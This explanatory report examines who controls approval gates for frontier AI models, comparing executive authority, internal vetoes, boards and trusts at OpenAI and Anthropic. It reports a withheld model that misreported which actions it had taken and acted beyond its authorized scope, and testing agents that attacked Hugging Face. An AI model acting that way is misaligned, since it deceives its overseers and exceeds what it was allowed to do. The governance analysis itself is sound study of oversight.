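# Who Controls the Approval Gates for AI Systems

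## What an approval gate is and which powers are held over it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Only a few companies build such models, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Between its first training run and its public release, a new model must pass several approval gates. An approval gate is a checkpoint that the model may not pass until a named person or body, called the approver, gives permission. The criteria are the written conditions that the model and its safeguards must meet.

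In product development, the word "gate" goes back to Robert Cooper, who devised his stage-gate method in the mid-1980s, according to Five is' interview with him, *Stage-Gate* (2013). Stages of work alternate with gates, which Cooper's *The Stage‐Gate Idea to Launch System* describes as quality checks and "Go/Kill" decisions.

Cooper wanted gates to keep companies from launching products that fail in the market. A gate for frontier AI guards mostly against harm to people outside the company, who have no say in whether a system is approved. That is a large part of why people argue so much about who should approve these systems.

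### The checkpoints in order

The earliest gate comes before a training run starts, or at set points during the run. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for an imaginary developer written by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, schedules light evaluations at every doubling of effective compute (roughly, the computing power that goes into training, adjusted for better methods). It also schedules them before new teams get access to the model and before the model gets new tools. In a real case in August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, on hold while smaller runs supplied evidence about the model's behaviour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

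The next checkpoint is internal deployment, the use of a model by its developer's own staff and systems before or without public release. Outsiders see very little of it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and they cite researchers who suspect that companies may largely lack internal procedures for deciding on such use. At least one developer, OpenAI, now describes such a procedure in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026). According to the company, a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before it moves from internal use to outside customers.

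In a limited release, the developer gives selected outside users access to the model. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 this way in June 2026, to a small group of vetted partners at the US government's request, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. General release then opens the model to the public. The developer can still withhold a model at this stage. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because internal tests showed that it did not meet safety standards, as Digital Journal reported in *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). In November, OpenAI described withholding a model more mildly, as holding it back when it needs more time.

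A model may have to pass the same gate twice. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) can require a new assessment when a model already in use changes significantly, such as when its weights are released. Weights are the numbers that make up the model, and anyone who has them can run and alter it. Gates also differ in how easily a developer can undo a mistake. A developer can pause a training run and resume it later, or quickly cut off partner companies' access, but it cannot recall weights that others have downloaded.

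A late gate also cannot prevent harm that happens before it. In July 2026, agents from OpenAI's own testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A gate at general release does not cover that testing.

### Frameworks, thresholds, safety cases and system cards

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. One example is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, whose second version, dated 15 April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that speed up AI research. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite the framework, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, so what follows about it applies to the April 2025 version.

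Safety frameworks can describe dangers more fully than they describe who has the authority to make decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer a fairly good score, 75%, for its protocol on go/no-go decisions, but still recommends more detail on who makes them and when.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers stricter safeguards under a safety framework. OpenAI sets two in each area, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, for example, a model counts as Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A High model needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A Critical model also needs them during development, and the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. On 7 August 2026,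 OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in a coming model called Astra. Being unable to rule out an ability is a lower bar than proving it exists, and it matters a good deal who decides which bar applies.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a specific activity is acceptably safe. Aviation and nuclear power have long used them. Anthropic committed in its 2025 policy to "affirmative cases", which Ziosi and colleagues class as safety cases for particular risks rather than for a model as a whole. They warn that a safety case cannot exclude dangers nobody has thought of, so for a technology this new it may reassure people more than it should. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" in a post that The Indian Express quotes in *How OpenAI plans to make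 training AI models safer*.

When a developer launches a model, it reports what it tested and what it found in a document called a system card. OpenAI's system card for o1, an earlier model, included the results of its tests on biological weapons. A system card informs the public about a decision that someone has already made, so it is not an approval gate.

### Five powers over one gate

People who argue over who controls a gate often mean different things by "control". It includes at least five separate powers, and one person may hold all of them or only one.

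Writing the criteria is one of the powers held over an approval gate. It is easy to overlook because the criteria look fixed by the time a dispute starts. Two OpenAI documents show how much discretion the company had in writing them. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which the company wrote to meet laws in California and the European Union, lists risks that start at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A model whose worst plausible misuse would kill 200 people meets the second threshold but not the first. In aviation, as Ziosi and colleagues note, the US Federal Aviation Administration, rather than the companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

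Judging the evidence is a separate job, since test scores rarely settle whether a model meets the criteria. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and under its 2025 framework it uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Two competent reviewers could disagree about the same results. The judge need not have any say over what happens next, and may be the company's safety staff, a testing firm, a government institute or an embedded evaluator, meaning an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access to its models, data and staff.

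Whoever gives permission decides whether to proceed on the basis of a finding, and accepts the risk that remains. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes "release gate regulation", which would separate the power to judge from the power to permit. Independent bodies would carry out tests, and regulators could in time use the results to authorise a release or to demand more tests, more safeguards or further training. OpenAI's 2025 framework gives the power to permit to the chief executive or a delegate.

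A veto is a power to block that the approver cannot override. If a head of safety writes "do not release" but the chief executive is free to release anyway, that is advice, however strongly worded. A veto also only lets its holder stop a model, not launch one.

An override is a power to reverse a decision already made at a gate. A board might halt a release that the chief executive approved, or a minister might allow the release of a model that an agency had blocked. The US government did something close to the first in June 2026. Anthropic had told the authorities that it planned to release a model called Fable 5, and they reportedly raised no objection, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. The government issued an export control order on 12 June, and Anthropic then disabled Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 for all users, TechCentral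 reported. An override issued after launch, however drastic, cannot undo what happened while the model was available.

### Whether advice binds, and what happens when time runs out

Two gates with the same criteria and the same people involved can still work quite differently because of two rules that seldom get much attention.

A review can be binding or advisory. An approver may proceed against the finding of an advisory review, but not a binding one. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, company leaders can decide without the internal advisory group, which has no ability to "filibuster".

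Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that reviewing a model without consequence is not meaningful oversight. Hatheway was criticizing a plan for advisory pre-release review, in which a government would examine a model before the public could use it, but a bad result would not necessarily block its release.

This goes too far as a general rule. An adviser's written objection makes it harder for an approver to claim ignorance later, and some reviewers have other means of pressure. For example, the review that President Trump set up by executive order in June 2026 was voluntary. Yet Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government would approve access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer during the preview, according to The Decoder, and the Commerce Secretary warned the company not to proceed without sign-off from more agencies. The order against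 Anthropic was only days old, so OpenAI had reason to treat the government's requests as more than voluntary.

The other rule is the default, which determines whether a model proceeds or waits if nobody decides in time. A review period with a fixed end favours release, unless the reviewer can extend it. The June order has such a limit, since developers may offer a model to the government for up to 30 days before trusted partners get it. OpenAI's new requirements for training in August 2026 favoured waiting. Staff could not continue their work until it met the requirements, however long that took, a company vice-president told reporters, according to Business Today. Under the company's monitoring rules, staff should also pause an activity if they cannot quickly establish that a serious alert is false, according to Help Net Security.

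The default outcome of an unfinished review determines who has to hurry. If the release must wait, a slow reviewer can block it without ever refusing, and so holds something like a veto that no document mentions. If the release can go ahead, the developer gains by handing over evidence late. OpenAI's clause against filibustering makes sense as a guard against advisers who stop a release by never finishing their advice, but it also removes one of the few ways advisers without a veto could force a delay.

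### An invented example

In this invented example, a developer called Halden has trained a model that breaks into six of ten well-defended test networks. Halden's framework sets the capability threshold at five, so the model has crossed it, and nobody at the company disputes that. The main safeguard is a filter that refuses requests for help with attacks. Testers got past it in 12 of 400 attempts.

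The safety staff say the safeguards are insufficient, and they want six more weeks. They argue that real attackers can try as often as they like, so a patient one will soon get past a filter that fails 3% of the time. The chief executive wants to release the model on Monday because a competitor will release a similar one within days and firms that defend networks are asking for this one. Halden's criteria require safeguards to "sufficiently reduce" the risk but don't specify a number, so both sides can claim to be following them.

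| The decision lies with | Who prevails | What happens on Monday |
|---|---|---|
| The chief executive | The chief executive; the staff's objection is advice | The model goes out |
| An internal veto holder, such as a board committee | The safety staff, if the veto holder agrees with them | The model waits if the holder blocks it |
| An outside certifier | Whichever side convinces the certifier | The model waits unless the certificate has come |
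| A government | The responsible agency, perhaps for reasons that neither side raised | The model waits unless permission has come |
| Nobody | The chief executive, who needs no one's agreement | The model goes out, and any reckoning comes later |

The table shows whose decision prevails, not whether that decision is right. A certifier could pass a filter that fails in the first week, and a committee could block a model that would have helped defenders more than attackers. The rows for the certifier and the government also assume that Halden must wait for their decision. If silence counted as consent, Halden could release the model if the agency had not finished by Monday. The first and last rows both end in release, but in the first, a named person has accepted the risk at a gate and has to answer for that decision.

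### Five views and four questions

Each row of the table has defenders. Some would leave the decision to company executives, while others would give a veto to safety staff, a board or a trust. Others would give the authority to independent outside assessors or to governments, and some think no one should need permission before release. Much of the disagreement is about four questions. Do gates inside companies still work under commercial pressure? Does it matter who appoints, pays and hurries the approver? Who writes the criteria, and which checkpoints do they cover? Who is accountable when a gate is unclear, disputed or bypassed?

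## The case for leaving the decision to company executives

An approver needs to know a great deal about a model, and nobody is better placed to know it than the executives of the company that built it. They can ask for any test result, training log or security report and question whoever produced it. Outsiders get less information. For instance, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company redact or summarise what it publishes about its tests to protect intellectual property or safety. An outside assessor can negotiate more access, but will still start later and know the model less well than a team that spent months training it.

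Executives can also weigh risks and benefits that no single specialist is responsible for. An expert on biological weapons can judge how much a model would help someone make one, but not whether withholding the model would leave hospitals more exposed to hackers, or what would happen if a rival launched something similar next week. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements in an area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities there and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that such a release has happened and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

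The sensible idea behind the clause is that if anyone can get the same dangerous help elsewhere, a strict filter may prevent little harm while still getting in the way of legitimate users. Someone with a view of the whole market has to notice when that point has come. The clause also looks like it invites companies to compete by weakening their safeguards, which the last condition is there to prevent.

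Another advantage is that executives can act quickly, though this applies to approving a launch as well as stopping one. A chief executive can call off a launch in an afternoon, while a regulator would first have to learn about the problem and understand the evidence. OpenAI's framework has a fast track for severe risks that develop quickly, in which the company's internal advisers process the report urgently and their chair works with its leadership on an immediate response.

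A single approver is also easier to hold responsible. If the chief executive alone makes a bad decision, everyone knows whom to ask about it, whereas each member of a twelve-person committee can blame the others.

The limits of current testing strengthen these arguments. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. In the public log of changes to its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). On the executive view, if tests can't settle the matter, the decision should fall to the executive, as the person who knows most and has to live with the result.

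### How a release decision moves through OpenAI

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the company's approval chain for releases. When OpenAI announced its separate Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, it still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

At OpenAI, the process starts with automated tests. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from different parts of the company. The group determines whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, or asks for deeper research, which can include laboratory studies by outside experts.

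If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report, which lists how the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each harm, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for further evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stricter conditions. Under the framework, the group should keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still dealing with the risk.

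Every recommendation goes to the chief executive or a designee ("OpenAI Leadership" in the framework). Leadership can approve or reject it, and accepts whatever risk remains. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

The Safety Advisory Group does have the final say on one matter, which is whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. This power is significant because a model outside the framework doesn't have to pass its approval gate. However, the group hardly rivals leadership's authority, because leadership appoints its members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs.

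The framework doesn't address several points that would matter in a dispute. It doesn't require leadership to give the group a reason for rejecting its advice. It gives the board committee "visibility into processes" but doesn't require anyone to tell the board before a launch. It commits the company to publishing the reasoning behind major deployments, but the list of what to publish doesn't include the group's recommendation. Employees can request a summary of that recommendation but the public can't, so outsiders might never find out if a chief executive overruled the group.

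The framework's chain of command also conflicts with its rule that a High model needs adequate safeguards before deployment. The Safety Advisory Group assesses whether the safeguards are adequate. If the group decides they aren't and the chief executive disagrees, the chief executive has the authority to deploy the model anyway, and the framework leaves unclear whether that would break the rule. In practice, the chief executive decides what the rule means, at least until the board steps in.

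OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework fills part of the gap. For the models it covers, the company must write down why the remaining risk is acceptable and under which foreseeable conditions that justification might stop holding. This supports the executive view, because a court or board can later compare the justification with what happened. But the framework also weakens that view, because it makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the European code. The legal duty under these laws therefore falls on the two companies, although the person who decides is identifiable.

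In November 2026, OpenAI described its reviews at each stage of a model's life in looser terms, saying that determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, under the oversight of the board committee. This wording leaves open whether the group still examines every case.

### Three vetoes over training

OpenAI has begun to set up a different chain of approval for training runs. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company described its guidelines as early and said it expected them to change.

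*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report for the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn, describes a process that begins with a written safety argument from the team behind the training run. A member of a different team then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and independently estimating the risk. The training team must respond. The documents then go to the research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. The senior leader in charge of the run is directly responsible for the safety argument and for the response to any incident, and this counts in performance reviews.

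This is still executive control, since all three veto holders are senior managers. The newsletter thezvi welcomed the guidelines but recommended also giving vetoes to the board and members of the technical staff, so that the vetoes would not all sit at one level of management. 卜's account does not settle whether the chief executive could override a veto.

Even so, OpenAI lets any one of three people stop a training run, but lets one person approve a release over the advice of a whole group. A defender of executive authority could say that the two decisions need different rules, because a release involves customers, rivals and public benefits that a head of safety isn't employed to weigh. But a release also exposes far more people to the model. If the company thinks a single approver might miss something about a training run, the same worry seems to apply to a launch.

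The approval chain for training runs provides more accountability than the one for releases. It requires a written argument, a written objection from a named opponent and a written reply before the decision. If the run goes wrong, investigators can see which warning the approvers had received. The chain also ties a leader's performance review to the outcome, which holds that leader accountable more directly than a general statement that the chief executive is in charge.

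### Anthropic's two decision-makers

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in May 2025, divided this power differently, between the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member whose job is to see that the company designs and carries out the policy properly. Together they made the final decisions on deployment and on whether the company had shown that a model was below a capability threshold. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in Anthropic's governance.

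A second decision-maker among the executives is, on paper, a modest check. The officer has a duty to the policy as well as to the business, and a chief executive who wants to launch has to persuade someone whose job is to object. But the check is only as strong as the officer's independence, and an officer whose job depends on the chief executive may find it hard to refuse to sign.

Anthropic replaced version 2.2 on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite built on published safety goals and on Risk Reports that cover all its deployed models. Version 3.3 followed on 26 May 2026. Because the rewrite was so extensive, the division of powers in version 2.2 doesn't establish who decides now. According to the log, version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic can pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if the policy doesn't require it, and version 3.2, in April,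 gave the trust some new powers over outside review of the Risk Reports.

| Developer and gate | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse | Document and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, release | Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a designee | The board | Preparedness Framework, version 2, 15 April 2025; under revision since August 2026 |
| OpenAI, release in the European Union | Safety Advisory Group | As above; the document refers to the Preparedness Framework | OpenAI Ireland's board has oversight; silent on reversal | Frontier Governance Framework, 28 May 2026 |
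| OpenAI, frontier training runs | The training team argues for the run; a member of another team writes the dissent | Research lead or vice-president, head of safety and chief scientist, each with a veto | No such power in 卜's account | Early guidelines, 28 September 2026 |
| Anthropic, release | Staff, in a report on the model's capabilities | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the trust learn of the decision before it takes effect | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2, 14 May 2025; replaced 24 February 2026 |

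The rules at two companies don't show how the rest of the industry makes these decisions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve developers with published policies, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, and each writes its own rules. An "executive decision" at another developer may not involve the same people, or give the board the same right to intervene, as one at OpenAI.

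### Two decisions to hold back

The best evidence for executive control is that companies have used it to withhold models. The clearest case is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, less than a month after releasing the previous model, GPT-6 Astra.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision in a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by thezvi. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, in that it didn't always tell users honestly which actions it had or hadn't taken. It was also worse at what OpenAI calls scope authorization. It went ahead with tasks without asking for permission, and it sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. OpenAI still hoped to train the same base model further and build later versions of GPT-6 from it.

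A rigid rule might have missed the problem in this case. The Preparedness Framework's thresholds concern dangerous abilities, and lying about a finished task isn't one of them. Under the framework, such behaviour matters mainly as evidence of whether there are good enough safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that acts against its developers' intentions. An outside certifier with a checklist of abilities could have passed this model. People inside the company saw that it behaved worse than the one they were already selling, and they had the authority to stop it.

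It is less clear who used that authority. Jain explained the test results, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, discussed the decision on CNBC, but neither said who made it. The April 2025 framework gave the decision to Altman or his designee. It is unknown whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended holding the model back, whether anyone senior wanted to release it, or whether the board played any part. These gaps matter for the argument about responsibility, because a chief executive who overruled a commercial team to stop the launch would be good evidence for the executive view. If everyone agreed that the model was poor, the episode shows little about what happens when people disagree.

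Altman's own description points towards the second possibility. He treated withholding the model as a normal business decision, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. Any sensible company would withhold a product its customers would dislike. Safety and commercial interest favored the same decision here, which makes this an easier test than a model that customers love but that endangers people who never use it.

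Anthropic used the same discretion differently in April 2026, when it limited who could use Claude Mythos Preview instead of shelving the model or releasing it to everyone. Executives are well placed to make that kind of choice because they know their customers and can widen or narrow access as evidence comes in. A certifier who can only pass or fail a model lacks that flexibility. But a company gives up less by restricting a release than by cancelling it, since some users still get the product, so a restricted release is weaker evidence that a company will give up something it badly wants.

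Both cases are also subject to selection bias. A company has good reason to publicize a decision to hold a model back, and good reason to keep quiet when its chief executive approves a launch over a safety team's objection. OpenAI's framework doesn't require OpenAI to publish such objections. The two refusals therefore show that executives can say no, but not how often they approved launches they should have refused.

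### The approver gains from the release

The main objection is that the person who decides whether a model is safe enough also profits if the answer is yes. A launch brings revenue, investors and an edge over rivals, and a chief executive's own position depends on all three. Most of the harm from a bad launch would fall on other people. When tests are inconclusive and the judgment is subjective, as Anthropic admits it sometimes is, even an honest executive who wants to launch will tend to find the reassuring reading more convincing. Seeing all the evidence doesn't help much with this bias, and may make things worse, because the executive can also choose which parts of the evidence others see.

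OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models when its annualised revenue had passed $40 billion and it was preparing for a stock market listing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. The outlet notes that such a company "has every reason to look lean". Splitting up a team does not necessarily end its work, and The Next Web infers OpenAI's priorities from the restructuring rather than from anything the company said. But the executives who had the power to split up the team were also the people its findings might have held back.

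Defenders of executive control reply that a company's mistakes hurt it in other ways, since it can lose lawsuits, customers and its reputation.

Liability is the most promising of these. For example, suppose Halden, the invented developer with the leaky filter, would earn an extra $1 billion by releasing on Monday instead of waiting six weeks. Suppose too that releasing on Monday carries a 10% chance of causing $20 billion of damage to others, and that courts would make Halden pay for all of it. Halden's expected liability would be $2 billion, so even a chief executive who cares only about money would wait.

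If the danger is instead a 1% chance of $500 billion of damage, which is in the range that OpenAI's framework calls severe, the expected damage is $5 billion, and the release is worse for the public than in the first case. But Halden can't pay more than it has. If it would go bankrupt after paying $40 billion, its expected bill is 1% of that, or $0.4 billion. This is less than the $1 billion it stands to gain, so the same chief executive launches. Liability therefore works worst on the catastrophes that approval gates are mainly there to prevent, because the damage exceeds what a company can pay. thezvi makes a similar point about OpenAI's training experiments: some expected damage might be acceptable if the company could pay for it and did, but unbounded damage is different.

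The calculation also assumes that courts can trace the harm to the model and act in time. In September 2026, Florida's attorney general tried to prevent harm by asking a court for an emergency order to halt ChatGPT's development until third parties had approved its guardrails. His motion used OpenAI's own warnings about the technology against the company. Thezvi, who is sympathetic to the aim, doubts that the suit has merit, and some commentators expect constitutional free speech protections to be an obstacle. The companies' safety frameworks may offer a stronger way to hold executives accountable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* observes that new laws increasingly build these documents into reporting requirements. An executive who ignores a published framework may then have to answer to a regulator as well as the press.

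Customers and reputation also put some pressure on executives. Businesses that let an AI agent act in their own systems will notice if it lies about what it did or goes beyond its instructions, and enterprise sales now bring OpenAI more revenue than ChatGPT, according to The Next Web. GPT-6.1 Astra had those faults, so market pressure may well have helped to stop it. But customers look after their own interests, so a firm that buys a model to write software has little reason to leave because the same model would help a stranger build a weapon, unless the scandal is large enough to embarrass its clients.

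Reputation also depends on what rivals do. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI says its September 2026 pause in training and evaluating its most capable models put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it made such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. A cautious executive can lose ground to a careless one, and the public may not be able to tell them apart until something goes wrong.

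The executives no longer claim all of this authority. In proposals that InfoCom reported on 1 December 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared standards that would require a company to show it has adequate safeguards whenever its models are about to pass a set level of ability. The company argued that society should decide how far AI should be allowed to surpass human intelligence. The proposals leave open how anyone would enforce such limits and what part governments would play.

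## The case for a veto held by safety staff, a board or a trust

Supporters of an internal veto argue that a chief executive shouldn't have the final say on whether a launch is safe, because investors and staff judge chief executives on launches. They mostly accept that a company's executives know its models best, but they want someone else in the company, with a different job, to be able to stop a model. They also think the chief executive shouldn't be able to overrule that decision.

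Companies already divide duties this way when money is involved. The manager who orders equipment usually can't also approve the payment, even at firms where nobody suspects the managers of stealing.

A company could give the veto to an outsider instead, but outsiders see less. In autumn 2026, Anthropic agreed to give staff from METR "employee-like access" to its offices, tools and systems. It still withheld some information that it thought was likely to leak, including its model architectures, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. An architecture is a model's basic design, and some safety researchers fear that new designs will make models harder to understand and control. A head of safety who knows the design can ask about that risk, but an outside assessor may never learn that the design is new.

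Insiders may also notice trouble earlier. Months before agents from OpenAI's testing attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees emailed top executives to warn that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly to release the models on time, and the company added no security measures, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of New York Times reporting. OpenAI said it takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for raising them.

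In this case the warning did reach the executives, but the two employees had no power to delay the tests. Their warning looks a little more convincing in hindsight than it would have at the time, since large companies get many warnings and plenty come to nothing. A company that let every worried employee stop work would get little done. But if one senior safety officer had held a veto over the tests, the executives would have had to persuade that officer before continuing.

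### Who inside the company should hold it

Safety staff know the evidence better than anyone else who might hold a veto, but they work for the person they would have to refuse. OpenAI reassigned the head of its Preparedness team, which handled catastrophic risks, in July 2024, and his successor left the role in 2025. The company announced neither change at the time, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. These moves may have had nothing to do with a disputed launch, but a veto holder whom executives can quietly reassign has a reason to use the veto sparingly. In 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, citing their handling of sensitive information, and the three warned that colleagues might now keep quiet, according to Financial Express's *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

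A chief executive can't fire a director as easily as an employee. But directors have other jobs, meet only occasionally, and depend on management for much of what they know. Trustees outside the company are more independent still, but probably know even less about any particular model. None of these groups is both well informed and hard to remove, which is a reason to give more than one of them a veto.

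*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the first version of that document, proposes roughly this kind of veto. It criticizes the company's structure because it "does not contain veto points" and treats decisions to proceed and decisions to halt alike. It proposes requiring all four groups in the chain to approve a risky deployment or further development past a checkpoint. A group could disagree with a decision without vetoing it, so ordinary judgment calls would stay with the company's leaders.

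The proposal makes it harder to go ahead than to stop, which makes sense if a mistaken stop causes a few weeks' delay while a mistaken launch may be impossible to undo. It makes less sense for a model that people urgently need. At Halden, the invented developer, waiting six more weeks would also leave the firms that defend networks without a tool they asked for.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

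OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. That September the company made it an independent committee of the board, and Altman left it. Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, Paul Nakasone, a retired US general, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

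Under OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leaders brief the Safety and Security Committee on the safety tests for major releases. The committee, "along with the full board", oversees launches and can delay a release until safety concerns are addressed. It also approves the framework that defines a successful safety result for a launch.

A committee that decides for itself when its concerns are settled can delay a model for as long as it likes, so the power to "delay" is in effect a power to "block". The phrase "along with the full board" is more of a problem, because it leaves unclear whether the four members could hold up a launch that the other directors wanted.

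OpenAI's 2025 restructuring strengthened the committee's power. OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, controlled by the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, and it needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to block the change. Both agreed in October 2025, on conditions. The committee remained part of the Foundation's board, and its chair could attend the commercial company's board meetings but not be a member of that board. Under California's memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, the committee can require safeguards, including halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

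That last condition allows much more than checking whether staff followed the rules. Halden's executives and safety staff could both claim to meet a vague requirement, and a committee with this power could hold the model without first settling whose reading was correct. The agreements also make the power harder to remove quietly, because two public officials have it in writing.

InfoCom reported in September 2026 that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases models such as Astra. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives the decision to the chief executive or a designee. Both accounts can be right if the chief executive approves a launch and the committee can then stop it. But under that arrangement, the company releases a model unless the committee intervenes, and the committee bases its decision on what the company's leaders have told it.

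It is hard to tell whether the committee has ever used its veto. Kolter declined to say in a November 2025 interview with the Associated Press, citing the confidentiality of the committee's proceedings. OpenAI has said the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 to meet its safety standards, which leaves open whether the committee asked it to. A veto can also work without being used, if executives drop models they expect the committee to reject, but outsiders can't distinguish that from a committee that never objects.

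The committee gained a more outspoken member on 9 September 2026, when Paul Christiano joined. Christiano, who helped develop a standard method of training language models from human feedback, wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that he didn't think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also urged the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee would be difficult to judge that way because it keeps its decisions private. According to Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, Christiano also observes the commercial company's board without a vote, which should give him a source of information besides briefings to the committee.

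The committee's clearest powers are over releases, but the attack on Hugging Face happened during testing. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who had negotiated the 2025 agreement, sued both the Foundation and the commercial company. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous "without proper oversight". OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

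### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 and designed it to be more independent of the business than a board committee is. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Christiano was one of the first five. The Trust's main power is to elect some of Anthropic's directors, with the number rising over time to a majority.

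This gives the trustees a lot of influence over who runs Anthropic but very little over any one model. If a trustee learned on Friday that a model due out on Monday had a serious flaw, the trustee could call the directors and the chief executive and argue for a delay. If they didn't agree, the Trust could start replacing directors, but the model would be out long before the new ones took their seats.

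On 29 April 2026, version 3.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the Trust more direct powers. The Trust may request an outside review of the company's Risk Reports, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the Trust regularly.

The Trust's power to approve reviewers is a real veto, because if Anthropic proposed a friendly consultancy, the trustees could refuse it and the company would have to find someone else. But the veto covers only who checks the evidence, and Anthropic can release a model without the Trust's permission. Risk Reports also cover models already deployed, so a critical review may arrive after customers have used a model for months. Version 3.3, in May, refined how the company updates its risk findings on individual models between regular reports, which could shorten that delay.

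A review that found a serious error would still give the trustees, and the directors they elect, a well-documented reason to demand changes before the next launch. Regular briefings matter too, because trustees can't ask for a review of something they haven't heard about. The Trust has more power than OpenAI's committee over who governs the company, but less over what the company releases.

### Safety cases and vetoes over training runs

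OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026 allow a veto at an earlier gate, before the company starts or continues a large reinforcement learning run. The training team writes a safety case, a member of another team writes a dissent, and the training team answers it. Any one of three senior reviewers can then stop the run.

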